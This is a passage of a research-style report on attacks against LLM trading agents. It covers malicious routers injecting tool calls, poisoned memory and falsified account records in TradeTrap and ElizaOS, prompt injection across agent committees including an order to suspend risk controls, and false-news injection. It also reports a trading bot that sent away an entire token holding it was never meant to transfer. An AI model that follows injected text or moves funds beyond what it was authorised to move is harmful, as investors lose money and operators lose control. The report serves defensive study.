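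Other evidence suggests that keys were stolen. Austen Allred, an entrepreneur whose wallet lost its Ether, said he saw no sign of anyone else logging into his Bankr account. According to Bitcoinist (2026), this suggested that the attacker had obtained private keys by other means. Bankr told victims to create new wallets on clean devices and check their computers for malware. That advice fits key theft better than it fits an attack using a misleading message to a bot, though a company might give it as a precaution before it knew the cause.

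The total is also uncertain. The Merkle gives at least $170,000, but that figure may come from the earlier attack on 4 May. It is close to the value of the tokens taken then, and The Merkle attributes the breach to coded messages that Grok translated, which also matches the earlier attack. Bitcoinist reports that some users claimed losses of up to $150,000 from a single wallet and that nobody had confirmed the total. Xian identified three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000, but some of that money may have come from elsewhere.

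According to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, the security firm Blockaid later counted a $216,000 loss at Bankr as the first reported case of an AI agent being manipulated into approving an unauthorised transaction. The description fits the 4 May attack, but the amount is higher than CryptoSlate's estimate for that attack.

Whether narrower permissions would have helped depends on how the attacker made the transfers. If he sent commands through the bot, a list of approved recipients could have stopped them. If he had the private keys, he may have been able to sign transfers without using Bankr's software, in which case limits inside that software would have been useless. Mao and colleagues discuss controls better suited to stolen keys, including wallets that require several signatures and hardware that prevents a key from being copied. Both can slow an agent that trades quickly.

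### The mistaken $250,000 transfer

An agent with withdrawal rights can also lose a large sum when nobody attacks it. On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. He asked it to turn the money into $1 million. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, strangers then created a token named after the bot and gave the bot 5% of the supply.

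Two days later, a user on X asked the bot for 4 SOL to treat an uncle's tetanus. The bot sent him all its Lobstar tokens and later wrote that it had meant to send $4. Pash had also told the bot to "make no mistakes", according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026), but this instruction did not limit what the bot could send.

The size of the loss depends on how one values the tokens. The bot's figure was about $250,000, while SolanaFloor, another cryptocurrency news site, valued the roughly 53 million tokens at $441,000. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers to absorb such a large sale near the quoted price. Pash might have received a similarly low amount if he had sold them all at once. The dollar value of the DRB tokens in Grok's wallet may also overstate what they could have been sold for.

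Pash blames the failure on a crash that reset the agent's session before the transfer. According to a blog post by the software company Edge & Node, Pash rules out deliberate prompt injection. An attacker who planted false entries in an agent's records might be able to cause a similar mistake. Edge & Node also says the whole episode could have been a marketing stunt. The blockchain records the transfer and the sale, but not whether the intended amount was only $4.

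The loss was possible only because the bot had permission to transfer the wallet's entire contents in one transaction, which a trading bot does not need in order to trade. If Pash wanted it to tip strangers, he could not have limited it to a list of approved recipients, but he could have given it a second wallet with perhaps $50 in it. He would then have lost at most $50 from the same mistake.

Mao and colleagues describe a related check that compares the model's intended transaction with the one the software is about to send. They note that an agent can reason correctly and still produce a wrong transaction through an encoding or unit-conversion error. Such a check would have caught the mismatch between "$4" and a transfer of 53 million tokens, provided the agent had recorded the $4 before it acted.

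### Malicious routers

Many developers reach models through a third-party API router, a service that forwards an agent's requests to one or more model providers and returns the responses. Routers can simplify billing and give access to cheaper models. They also read every message in plain text, including any passwords or keys, and can alter the responses, so even a sound decision can be changed before it reaches the agent. No provider attaches a cryptographic signature that would let the agent detect such a change.

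*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 428 routers, 28 bought from online shops and 400 collected free from public communities. Nine routers, one of them paid, injected malicious code into tool calls. Two used triggers to avoid detection. Seventeen accessed login details for Amazon's cloud service that the researchers had planted. One took Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from a wallet whose private key the researchers had deliberately exposed.

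About 2% of the sample injected code. The share of all agent traffic at risk may differ, because the researchers looked mainly at free services and did not weight routers by their number of users. The study is a preprint and did not test trading agents specifically. In an X post reproduced by Daniel Frances for the news site Coinspeaker, Chaofan Shou also wrote that a router had drained a client's $500,000 wallet. The paper's abstract reports only the theft from the researchers' own wallet, so the larger loss needs separate confirmation.

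For a trading agent, a malicious router could replace "buy 100 shares" with "buy 400 shares", or with a transfer if the agent has a tool for one. The permission at fault is the authority to run whatever tool call comes back. Liu and colleagues tested three defences that run on the user's side:

- a policy gate that blocks any action it cannot confirm as allowed
- a screen for unusual responses
- a log that nobody can alter afterwards

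A gate that allows only trades would stop the transfer, but it would also allow the larger purchase unless it limited order size. A log helps with the investigation but doesn't recover the loss. Connecting directly to the model provider removes the router, and keeping private keys out of the agent's messages protects them from a router that reads messages without changing them.

### Narrowing permissions

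These cases suggest separating an agent's authority to trade from its authority to transfer funds. Anchorage Digital, which holds cryptocurrency for institutions, recommends in its developer guidance that customers use separate keys for internal and external transfers, and tells them never to let an agent approve a withdrawal. Coinbase gives agents an isolated account in which the user sets the available capital, permitted assets and maximum trade size, according to Finder.

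The choice of permitted assets matters because a trade can have the same effect as a transfer. On many blockchains, anyone can create a token, so an attacker could create one, offer it at an absurdly high price and trick an agent into buying it with its owner's money. The same kind of theft is possible with a thinly traded stock, but it is slower. Both are much harder if the agent can trade only a short list of heavily traded shares.

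A limit low enough to make theft unprofitable may also prevent the agent from selling a large position in time. Mao and colleagues recommend tying each permission to a specific task instead of granting standing control over a wallet. This works well for an agent that rebalances a portfolio once a month, because its owner can predict the orders it will need. An agent that reacts to unexpected news needs more freedom to trade, so narrow permissions protect the money in its trading account less well than the rest of the owner's money.

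### When approval becomes routine

Owners who cannot list the permitted actions in advance may prefer to approve each one, but approval is a weak safeguard once it becomes a habit. Suppose an agent proposes 20 orders a day and one in a thousand is harmful. The first harmful order will appear after about 50 days on average, and by then the owner may be approving orders without reading them. Hospital staff who hear many false alarms similarly respond less reliably to real ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

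Many users skip approval. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected decoy services and recorded 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also counted 401 sessions already in "YOLO mode", where the agent acts without asking for confirmation. These people were writing software through insecure services, and investors may be more careful with their savings. Even so, the count suggests that an approval step offers little protection if users can easily turn it off. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that router attacks are particularly effective in the most autonomous mode.

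An owner who reads carefully can still approve a harmful order if the information she sees is false. If a forged report has misled the agent, the agent's summary will make the trade look sensible. A malicious router could also alter the order and rewrite the explanation to match. The approval screen should show the exact order or recipient, taken from the software that will execute the transaction, and the owner should check important news in another source.

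Robinhood also sends a notification after each agent trade. The notification can alert a customer to a run of bad orders, but comes too late to prevent the first one. According to The Decoder, Robinhood warns that agent trading may be hard to monitor or stop in real time.

Approval works better when requests are rare. An owner could let the agent make small trades without approval and require confirmation for a new recipient or an unusually large order. Under that rule, the transfers from Grok's wallet and from Lobstar Wilde would each have produced a single, conspicuous request. Anchorage Digital requires several people to approve every external transfer. The delay is usually acceptable because few investors need to send money to a new address within seconds. But an agent selling during a sudden price fall may not have time to wait for a person, so its trades need limits that software can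 enforce immediately.

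## Tampering with an agent's memory, records and messages

Narrow permissions limit the losses from a bad decision, but they don't protect an agent that reasons sensibly from false information about its own account or past. An attacker can plant such information in the agent's memory of earlier notes and decisions, or in the account state, which is the software's record of cash, shares held and completed orders. In a committee of agents, the attacker can also falsify the messages that pass from one role to the next.

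In the shoe-manufacturer example, a false note might be that the shares rose after each of the company's last three profit warnings, which would make the agent more likely to buy after the next one. A false account state might show no shares when the customer owns 100, so the agent buys another 100. A false message might be an analyst's summary that mentions a fraud investigation nobody has announced. These cases need different defences because a broker can confirm how many shares the customer owns but has no record that would confirm or refute a lesson about profit warnings.

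### Why a false record lasts

An instruction hidden in a press release normally affects only the decisions for which the agent reads that release. A false entry in memory can affect every decision for which the agent retrieves it, and the attacker needs no further access. The agent may also save new notes based on the false entry. For example, if an invented loss leads it to avoid a stock, it will record that it avoided the stock. This second note is accurate, and it stays in memory even if the original entry is deleted.

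Wang and Saxena add that losses from a poisoned memory look like ordinary market noise, which delays detection. As a rough illustration, suppose the customer's $20,000 account normally gains or loses about $200 a day, and a planted note costs it $10 a day on average. After 21 trading days the note has cost $210, while chance alone would typically have moved the account by about $900. The loss grows in proportion to time, while random movement grows with the square root of time. The loss therefore eventually stands out, but only after about 1,600 trading days, or more than six years, does it reach twice the typical random movement, a common statistical threshold. By then the note has cost $16,000, and an owner who watches only her returns will probably have blamed the strategy long before suspecting the records.

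### The TradeTrap experiments

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, measured what several kinds of tampering do to an agent's returns. They divide a trading agent into four components:

- market intelligence, which gathers prices and news
- strategy formulation, which covers the prompts and the model's reasoning
- portfolio and ledger handling, which tracks positions, orders and account history
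- trade execution

They describe possible attacks on all four, but their experiments cover only the first three.

The tests used two kinds of agent. In an adaptive agent, modelled on the open-source project AI-Trader, the language model chooses which tools to call and when. A procedural agent, like the open-source NoFX and ValueCell, goes through fixed stages of analysis, decision and order. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index in a backtest on prices from October 2025. Each test introduced one attack and left everything else unchanged.

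The table gives the month's return and the largest drawdown, which is the account's biggest fall in value from a peak to a later low.

| Attack | Agent | Return: clean → attacked | Largest drawdown: clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| False news | Adaptive | 11.59% → 5.26% | 4.67% → 4.92% |
| False news | Procedural | no clean run with news → 5.83% | no clean run with news → 0.99% |
| Altered prompts | Adaptive | 7.81% → 0.89% | 2.33% → 8.12% |
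| Altered prompts | Procedural | 0.91% → 0.57% | 1.59% → 1.83% |
| Poisoned position files | Adaptive | 7.81% → 1.88% | 2.33% → 3.41% |
| Poisoned position files | Procedural | 0.99% → −0.17% | 1.53% → 1.74% |
| Falsified account feedback | Adaptive | 7.81% → 9.83% | 2.33% → 3.12% |
| Falsified account feedback | Procedural | 0.91% → −61.02% | 1.59% → 91.97% |

The altered prompts reversed the cues for which signals favour buying and which favour selling. The adaptive agent made 391 trades instead of 47, and at one point it had almost the whole account in a single stock. The backtest charged no fees and assumed no slippage, so the real cost of 391 trades would have been higher.

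The poisoned position files are the clearest case of memory poisoning. The attack periodically added invented trades to the files from which the agent reads its holdings. These entries had genuine timestamps and market prices, and recorded sales of existing positions and purchases of other stocks with the proceeds. The adaptive agent's return fell by almost six percentage points, but its volatility also fell and its account never dropped more than 3.41% from a peak, so nothing in the account's daily value would have looked alarming.

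Falsified account feedback had the most extreme effects. The true record of trades stayed correct, but the software that reported holdings to the agent returned a false figure. The adaptive agent always saw a holding of zero in the target stock, so it kept buying. Because the market rose that month, the attack increased its return, and an owner who looked only at profits would have thought the agent was performing well. The procedural agent always saw shares that it could sell, so it kept selling. Because the backtest allowed short selling, the agent built up a short position in a rising market, and its $5,000 shrank to about $1,929.

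The procedural agent's positions averaged about 6.5 times the value of its account. A broker's margin rules would normally prevent this, and an account that cannot sell short would have rejected the sell orders once the shares were gone. The simulator had no such limits, so the 61% loss overstates the damage false feedback would do in most retail accounts.

Yan and colleagues conclude that procedural agents cope better with false information from outside but are more vulnerable to corrupted records. The evidence for both claims is thin. They describe the procedural agent's 5.83% return under false news as close to its clean baseline, but their other tables give that baseline as 0.91% or 0.99%. In the feedback test, the two agents received opposite falsehoods, one of which led to gains in a rising month and the other to losses. The position-file attack is evidence against the claim about corrupted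 records, since the adaptive agent lost about five times as many percentage points as the procedural one. All of these results come from a single month, and the tables report one figure per setting with no range across repeated runs.

### Who could carry out these attacks

Planting false news requires no access to the operator's system, because outsiders can write to the feeds the agent reads. The other attacks in the table all assume such access. Yan and colleagues edited the agent's own system and decision prompts, which an outsider normally cannot reach, although they call this "prompt injection". Poisoning the position files requires permission to write to the operator's storage, and falsifying the feedback requires changing the code that reads positions. An attacker with that much access might find it easier to steal the account's login details, though tampering with records could go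 unnoticed for longer.

Another experiment used a compromised tool server, which may belong to an outside company. The server behaved normally until a set date. On 22 October it reported that Microsoft had fallen to $200 and Apple to $100, drops of about 60%, and the adaptive agent bought five shares of Microsoft and nine of Apple. The next day the server reported a rebound and the agent sold everything. On 24 October the agent made no trade, and its log still listed the nine Apple shares.

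Yan and colleagues attribute that last error to the model losing track of its holdings. However, according to their appendix, that day's input included a reconciliation that showed some shares retained, so the false holding may have come from the planted data. They report no return for this attack.

### Planting memories from outside

Some attackers can write to an agent's memory without breaking into the system that stores it. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) distinguishes direct memory injection, which changes the stored files or conversation logs, from indirect memory injection, in which an earlier manipulation leads the agent to save a false entry itself. The position-file attack in TradeTrap was direct. Indirect injection needs only a channel through which the agent accepts text, such as a public chat.

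*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan et al., 2025) demonstrated indirect injection against ElizaOS, a framework for agents that can move cryptocurrency. ElizaOS stores successful transactions in memory and adds them to the model's context on every later request. Its defences stopped basic prompt injection, but text that imitated the format of its memory entries could enter the store, where it looked like part of the agent's own history. All of ElizaOS's plugins share one memory, so an entry planted through Discord could affect a different user who contacted the agent on X.

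This attack could lead the agent to send assets without authorisation. Wang and Saxena, who cite this work, report that memory injection succeeded more often than prompt injection against such agents, and that defences against prompt injection did little once the stored context was corrupted. This is probably because those defences examine incoming messages, while the false entry is already in the agent's memory.

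The result may not hold for agents that trade shares. An unauthorised transfer is a single action that is easy to count, whereas a planted trading lesson may only make some purchases slightly more likely.

### Weaknesses in released code

Several published stock-trading agents may be open to the same attack because their software barely checks its memory. Wang and Saxena audited seven code releases and found that four (FinMem, FinAgent, FinRobot and TradingAgents) save memory or retrieval data to disk and reuse it without validating it. FinMem and FinAgent also load these stores with pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program opens the file. An attacker who tampered with a memory file could therefore take over the computer as well as mislead the model.

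TradingAgents keeps a log of past decisions and the lessons drawn from them, and separates the entries with a marker that the model can also produce. If text from outside gets the model to write that marker, the log can end up with a forged decision and an invented lesson, which the program will feed into later runs.

The audit found two releases that run model-written code directly on the operator's computer. ContestTrade's default stock-selection tool extracts Python from the model's reply and executes it. FinRobot's default assistants also run such code locally, without a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what code can touch) or human approval. News and social-media posts share the model's context with these tools, so a malicious headline could lead the model to write harmful code that then runs. Limits on the trading account would not protect the operator's other files and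 passwords from that code.

Two releases also expose credentials. When FinRobot fails to download a company filing, the error message it returns to the model contains the access token for the data service. FinAgent prints its market-data key to standard output, where logs may capture it. Either credential would let an attacker use the operator's data subscription, but not place trades.

StockAgent simulates a market of agents that can all post to a forum. The software copies each post unfiltered into all the other agents' prompts for the next day, so one compromised agent can reach all the others at once.

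Wang and Saxena inspected code rather than attacking running systems, so their audit identifies openings but gives little evidence of how often attacks through them would succeed. A company that builds a product from one of these research prototypes may fix the faults, but it may equally copy them. The code is popular, and TradingAgents alone has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub.

### False messages between roles

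Committees of agents are an appealing defence because several roles examine each decision and one might notice a falsehood. Whether this works depends on where the falsehood enters and which role makes the final decision.

*Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems* (ICLR 2026) divides the committee into analyst, researcher, trader and risk manager, and tests each role with attacks suited to what it reads. In tests on six large technology stocks, all four roles were vulnerable, and the effects of prompt-based attacks spread through the rest of the pipeline. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same roles and attacks, so the two studies are closer to one line of evidence than to two.

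Na and colleagues tested five assets (Bitcoin and the shares of Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) over 61 trading days in early 2026. They chose dates after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. To compare roles, they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The attack success rate is the share of days on which the attack changed the committee's final decision to the one the attacker wanted, excluding days when the committee would have made that decision anyway.

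| Attack | Role attacked | Success when the target is "sell" | Success when the target is "buy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False articles among the news | Analyst | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Instructions hidden in social-media posts | Analyst | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| A researcher told to argue for the target | Researcher | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| A trader told to reverse its decisions | Trader | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| A false order to suspend risk controls | Risk manager | 95.5% | 98.9% |

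The attacks on the analysts need only web content, a tenth of which the attacker controlled. The other three assume that the attacker can tamper with an agent's prompt inside the pipeline. Na and colleagues therefore warn against reading the table as a ranking of roles. The attack on the risk manager combined inside access with a forceful instruction. Because the risk manager makes the final decision in this design, the attack overrode the earlier analysis and debate, and no later stage could correct it. The rate for the trader may be low because an uncompromised risk manager rejected some of the reversed decisions, but the study did not isolate this effect.

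A changed decision doesn't always cost money. In a backtest with $100,000, the typical successful attack on the risk manager did not change the account's final value, and the average attempt cost the account $43. An attack can succeed without causing a loss if, for example, it triggers a sell order in an account that holds no shares. An attack success rate near 100% therefore shows that the attacker controls the decisions, but the financial damage depends on which decisions they change.

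The study also compares four ways of connecting three analysts: a chain, a central coordinator, a decentralised arrangement and a hybrid. None was robust in every case. Majority voting helped only when the honest agents outnumbered the compromised ones and agreed with each other. For example, one compromised analyst voting "sell" loses if both honest analysts vote "hold", but decides the result if they split between "hold" and "sell".

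*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for committees. The researchers gave an agent built on GPT-4o-mini social-media posts about Apple, varied the share of negative posts planted by an attacker from 15% to 75%, and measured how far the attack moved the forecasts at each stage. In a committee with separate analysts for social media, news and company accounts, the attack still moved the coordinator's forecast, but at most about half as far as the social-media analyst's, because the other two analysts had clean data.

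Losses also depended on how the agents were arranged. Planted posts reduced the month's return by 5.2 to 6.2 percentage points for a single agent that read all three kinds of data together, by 0.6 to 4.4 points for the committee with one coordinator, and by 0.3 to 2.4 points for a version with two coordinators that exchanged views. The single agent had the same clean news and accounts as the committees, so access to clean data does not explain the difference. The committees' separate reports may keep a large number of posts from crowding out the other data in the prompt.

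These figures cover one stock in November 2021, a period that GPT-4o-mini's training data may include. With two coordinators, the loss was smaller when 75% of the posts were false than when 45% were, which suggests chance accounts for some of the variation. Sua and colleagues also assume the planted posts get past any filter the system uses.

The two sets of results are compatible because the attacks target different stages of the process. Sua and colleagues' attacker corrupts one of three sources near the start, where the other two can offset it, while Na and colleagues' most successful attacker corrupts the end. Adding analysts is therefore a reasonable defence against bad posts, but it does not protect against a compromised final role.

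### When one message can start an outbreak

A false message does more damage if each agent that reads it passes it on. Wang and Saxena borrow a simple model from the study of epidemics to estimate when this happens:

R = k × p

Here k is the number of agents that read each message, and p is the chance that a reader both follows the malicious text and forwards it. R is the average number of new agents compromised by each compromised agent. The spread dies out if R is below 1 and can keep growing if R is above 1, although it may still die out early by chance.

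For p, Wang and Saxena use attack success rates from *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Each LivePI case combines one of seven places where the agent encounters the malicious text, one of 12 families of techniques for presenting it, and one of five harmful goals. Of the 420 possible combinations, 169 were feasible to run. In 150 of these, the agent encounters the text in emails, local documents or pages on Gist, a text-sharing service. Wang and Saxena report that the attacks succeeded in 10.7% of cases (equivalent to 18 of the 169) against Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant of the models they list from LivePI.

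With nine readers per message, R is 9 × 0.107 = 0.96, so an outbreak should fade. A tenth reader raises R to 1.07, and an outbreak can grow once R is above 1. In StockAgent's forum, 11 agents are enough for this because every agent reads every post. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 29.6% of cases, so it takes only four readers per message to bring R above 1.

The chance of a lasting outbreak follows from one more equation. Let q be the chance that an outbreak starting from one agent eventually dies out. It dies out only if, for each of the k readers, either the reader does not forward the text (probability 1 − p) or the reader does forward it but the outbreak starting from that reader dies out (probability p × q). For k independent readers this gives

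q = (1 − p + pq)^k

and the smallest solution between 0 and 1 is the answer. At p = 0.107, the chance of a lasting outbreak, 1 − q, is 14% with ten readers and 85% with 20. Because R depends only on the product of k and p, a model that is ten times harder to fool provides no net protection if its messages reach ten times as many agents.

Wang and Saxena treat 10.7% as an upper reference for p because LivePI counts an attack as successful when the agent pursues the harmful goal. To spread, the text must also get the agent to forward it, and some agents would do one without the other. However, attacks tuned against one model and then used on another can succeed much more often. In another study that Wang and Saxena cite, such attacks succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, and at that rate two readers per message are enough for the text to spread.

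The model also assumes that each reader responds independently, which is doubtful when many agents run the same LLM. Of the 15 designs in the FARSIGHT study, 12 use the GPT-4 family. In the extreme case, a text works on either every agent or none. Then only about 11% of malicious texts would spread, even with 20 readers, but those would reach every agent. An attacker could find one by testing texts on their own copy of the agent, so the average rate would offer little protection.

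The model also assumes that every message reaches agents that have not seen the text before. In a committee of six roles, there are soon no new readers left, so the model describes only the early phase of spread in a large population. It leaves out harm that spreads through market prices, which does not require a compromised reader.

### Checking records, notes and messages

False account state is the easiest of these problems to detect, because the broker keeps its own record of what the customer owns. Separate software can fetch the broker's figures before each order and block the order if they differ from the agent's. In the falsified-feedback test, a comparison with the correct trade log, which existed throughout, would have exposed the attack on the adaptive agent right after its first purchase of the target stock, when the log showed shares and the agent still saw none. The check needs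 its own code for reading positions, because an attacker who has altered the agent's code could otherwise falsify both readings. It must also allow for orders still being filled, which cause harmless differences.

Broker data cannot confirm a note about how a stock tends to behave. For such notes, Wang and Saxena recommend a write gate, which is software that controls what enters long-term memory. It would admit only observations that come from a trusted source and are consistent with market data, and quarantine the rest until they are confirmed, so that no single event could create a lasting instruction. The gate also needs to check who wrote each entry, because false entries can be consistent with market data. The invented trades in TradeTrap, for example, carried genuine prices and timestamps.

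Recording the author of each entry also helps with the clean-up. If every decision lists the notes that influenced it, the owner can find and remove later notes that were based on a false one. Wang and Saxena regard such tamper-evident memory as an open problem. Even when a gate works, it slows the agent's learning from real events, because the agent must wait for confirmation.

Agents should treat messages from other agents with the same suspicion as text from the web. In Wang and Saxena's proposal, software between the agents treats each message as data that cannot issue instructions, and limits how many agents one message can reach. The filter lowers p and the limit lowers k. Filters for self-copying text have done well in tests, and one caught every example in its evaluation while wrongly flagging 1.5% of harmless cases. However, Wang and Saxena cite a study in which attackers who adapted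 to their target got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The limit on how many agents a message can reach does not depend on recognising the attack.

Neither measure stops a compromised analyst from reporting, in plain and harmless-looking prose, that the shoe manufacturer is under investigation. To check such a claim, the trader role would need the original source as well as the summary. A compromised risk manager can override everyone else, so the software that sends orders should apply its own limits to each order the risk manager approves.

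## False news as an attack on trading decisions

An attacker who cannot reach an agent's prompts, memory or account records can still use information injection: he publishes something false and waits for the agent to read it. In Wang and Saxena's notation, where the agent decides π(m, x) from market data m and text x, the attacker appends a passage a to the text, and the attack succeeds if

π(m, x ⊕ a) ≠ π(m, x)

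where ⊕ means "followed by". The same formula describes indirect prompt injection, so the difference lies in the content of a. In prompt injection, a contains an instruction that competes with the owner's, such as an order to ignore a position limit. In information injection, a contains a claim about the world, and the owner has told the agent to act on such claims.

Suppose the owner of 100 shares in the shoe manufacturer has told her agent to sell if the company's management gets into serious legal trouble. Someone posts a false report that the chief executive was arrested overnight, and the agent sells. An auditor who read the log would find that the agent broke no rules and followed the owner's instruction correctly, but acted on a false report.

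### Why filters miss a plausible report

A filter that searches for commands will miss the false report of the chief executive's arrest because the report contains none. A better filter might look for signs of forgery in the wording, but a true report and a false one can be identical, so analyzing the text alone cannot show whether the arrest happened.

How well a filter works depends on the share of forged reports it blocks and the share of genuine reports it blocks by mistake. If forged and genuine reports are worded alike, the two shares must be equal. A filter that blocks 90% of forged reports of arrests will then also block 90% of genuine ones, and the agent will miss most of the news it was built to trade on.

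Real forgeries are not always that good, and a filter can catch a careless one. But Wang and Saxena estimate that a language model can write a convincing forgery for less than a cent, so attackers have little reason to be careless. Wang and Saxena limit the argument to filters that judge a single item by its text alone. Software that checks who published the item, or whether anyone else has confirmed it, uses information outside the text.

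### The Emulex and Associated Press hoaxes

False news moved share prices long before language models could trade. In August 2000, Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old former employee of the press-release distributor Internet Wire, was losing money on a short sale of Emulex, a Californian technology company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2000) alleged in Litigation Release 16671 that on the evening of 24 August he emailed Internet Wire, posing as a representative of Emulex, and asked it to issue a press release. Internet Wire published it at 9:30 the next morning. The release claimed that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounting, that the chief executive had resigned, and that the company would revise its earnings from a profit to a loss.

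At 10:13 a news service ran a headline based on the release. In the next 16 minutes, 2.3 million shares were traded and Emulex lost $2.2 billion in market value. Nasdaq halted trading in the stock at 10:29, after Emulex told it the release was false. According to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001), the price had fallen from $103.94 to $43.00, but closed that day at $105.75. Jakob pleaded guilty to fraud and received 44 months in prison.

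The $2.2 billion figure values every Emulex share at the lowest price, although most holders never sold. Even if all 2.3 million shares traded had sold at $43, the sellers would have received about $140 million less than at the earlier price. The SEC put investors' actual trading losses in the millions of dollars.

In the second hoax, on 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press (AP) account on Twitter, now X, and posted one sentence saying that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. Selyukh (2013), in *Hackers send fake market-moving AP tweet on White House explosions*, reported that American markets plunged within three minutes. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Reuters data. That loss is far larger than Emulex's because the index covers hundreds of companies, but the index fell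 by only about 0.9%. Some traders blamed automated trading for the speed of the fall and the rebound.

Both hoaxes depended on a channel that traders already trusted. Jakob knew how Internet Wire handled its customers' releases, and the hackers had to steal a password. An LLM trading agent may read posts from accounts that nobody has heard of, so an attacker might not need such knowledge or a stolen password.

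### An attacker who can only post

*Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena's preprint of October 2026, tests this weaker attacker. The attacker can post text on public channels that the agent's software collects from, such as X, Reddit or an imitation press-release site, but does not know which model or prompt the agent uses, cannot alter its software and has no money to trade with.

Wang and Saxena wrote 62 short templates. Of these, 25 vary the technique of deception and 37 vary the event, from takeover rumours to inflation figures. They report results on 15 American stocks for all 25 templates in the first group and 22 in the second. Including several smaller experiments, the total is about 10,000 decisions.

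Wang and Saxena attacked the simple GPT-4o-mini agent described earlier, which was instructed to follow price trends. For each stock, they recorded the agent's decision without an attack, then ran each technique template ten times. They counted a run as a success if the action or the number of shares changed. They also ran the agent 150 times with no false text, and its decision never changed, so random variation does not explain the results.

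| Injected text | Share of decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A specific false event, such as an arrest | 79.1% |
| An invented table of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A claim that sentiment has shifted, with no facts | 50.7% |
| **All false information** | **61.7%** |
| Prompt injection that claims special authority | 22.8% |
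| **All prompt injection** | **13.8%** |

Two templates changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every repetition. One reported the arrest of the chief executive, and the other the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue. On three stocks, the attacks still worked every time when the researchers added up to 240 other headlines, although these were general market commentary and none contradicted the false claim. The agent usually checked which company a report was about, since a report that named one company changed decisions about another in only 7% of cases.

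The comparison between false news (62%) and prompt injection (14%) is less clear-cut than it looks. The researchers used standard injected commands and did not adapt them to the agent. The agent had no tools, so commands to misuse a tool could not work as intended, and excluding them raises the prompt-injection figure to 16.2%. Some of the "information" was also partly instruction, because templates in the one-sided group included an instruction to consider only the evidence they listed. In the main tests, a label marked the injected text as adversarial. Wang and Saxena later tested false news without the label but did not report the same test for prompt injection. Still, the results show that an agent can resist standard prompt injection fairly well and act on false news.

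### What a changed decision is worth

The success measure counts any change in the agent's decision, including changes that earn the attacker nothing. This matters most for bad news, because the agents in the main tests owned no shares in the stock. When a false arrest report changed "hold" to "sell", the order could only open a short position, which Robinhood's agent accounts did not allow in their first months. When the report changed "buy" to "hold", it only prevented a purchase. The false arrest report has a perfect score, but it might not have caused any trades in an account without short selling.

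Wang and Saxena tested agents that already owned the stock, and the attack's success rate was 0%. The reference agent sold its shares in these tests with or without the false news, so the news could not change the decision, and the 0% rate does not reflect resistance to the attack. The benchmark therefore leaves open whether a false report can make an agent sell shares it would otherwise keep.

False good news leads to trades more directly than false bad news, because an agent without shares can respond by buying. A false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, compared with 22% for a false report of weak earnings. Across all the event templates, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the attacker intended.

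A single false report had little financial effect. In a two-month backtest on six stocks, with $10,000 of the customer's money and another $10,000 borrowed, one false item left the account better off by an average of $30 when the news was good and $125 when it was bad. False bad news repeated throughout the period cost an average of $309, while repeated good news gained $1,309, mostly from one stock that rose sharply. Whether the trades the attacker caused lost money depended on how the market moved. TradeTrap likewise found false stories behind the procedural agent's decisions in a month when the agent made money.

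### Wording and the agent's plans

According to Wang and Saxena, the form of a false report matters more than its content. Removing either the source or the urgent wording from a false arrest report cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. Adding a phrase such as "unconfirmed reports suggest" to their strongest templates reduced success by 60–80%.

If this holds generally, an attacker only has to imitate the style of breaking news. But the fall to 0% comes from one template on one stock, with five runs for each wording, and other evidence suggests the opposite. *The Corroboration Illusion*, a 2026 preprint by Lu and Zhang that Wang and Saxena cite, planted machine-written articles in the news that forecasting models retrieve and found that the publisher's name did not change the effect.

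They also report that the attack's success depends on what the agent was going to do. An invented table of indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent was going to hold, but only 12% when it was going to buy. Their explanation is that the false table cannot outweigh real indicators that support a purchase. A simpler explanation is that the invented tables were favourable to the stock. An agent that already plans to buy has no reason to change its decision when it reads more good news, so the attack fails under this measure whether or not the agent believes the table.

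A cautious trading style offers some protection against false news. On five stocks, false events changed 70% of decisions when the agent was prompted to trade aggressively and 28% when it was prompted to trade conservatively. The conservative agent's decisions never changed on the three stocks it would have left alone, but on the two it was going to buy, they changed at least as often as at the medium setting.

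### Two other attacks on the news

Wang and Saxena compare their method with other researchers' news-based attacks on trading agents. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov altered a single day's headlines using hidden text and characters that look normal to a person but differ to a computer. The system they attacked combined a price forecast with a language model's reading of the news, and the attack reduced its annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. Standardising characters and removing hidden text should stop much of this attack, but would not stop a false statement written in ordinary text.

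AutoRedTrader, a system by Liu, Yu and colleagues, repeatedly rewrites its misinformation in response to the victim's decisions. It reached a success rate of 26.67% in a simulation using Bitcoin data. Wang and Saxena point out that their own templates did better without any feedback from the victim. The figures come from different agents, assets and test environments, so they do not show which method is stronger.

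### Larger and newer models

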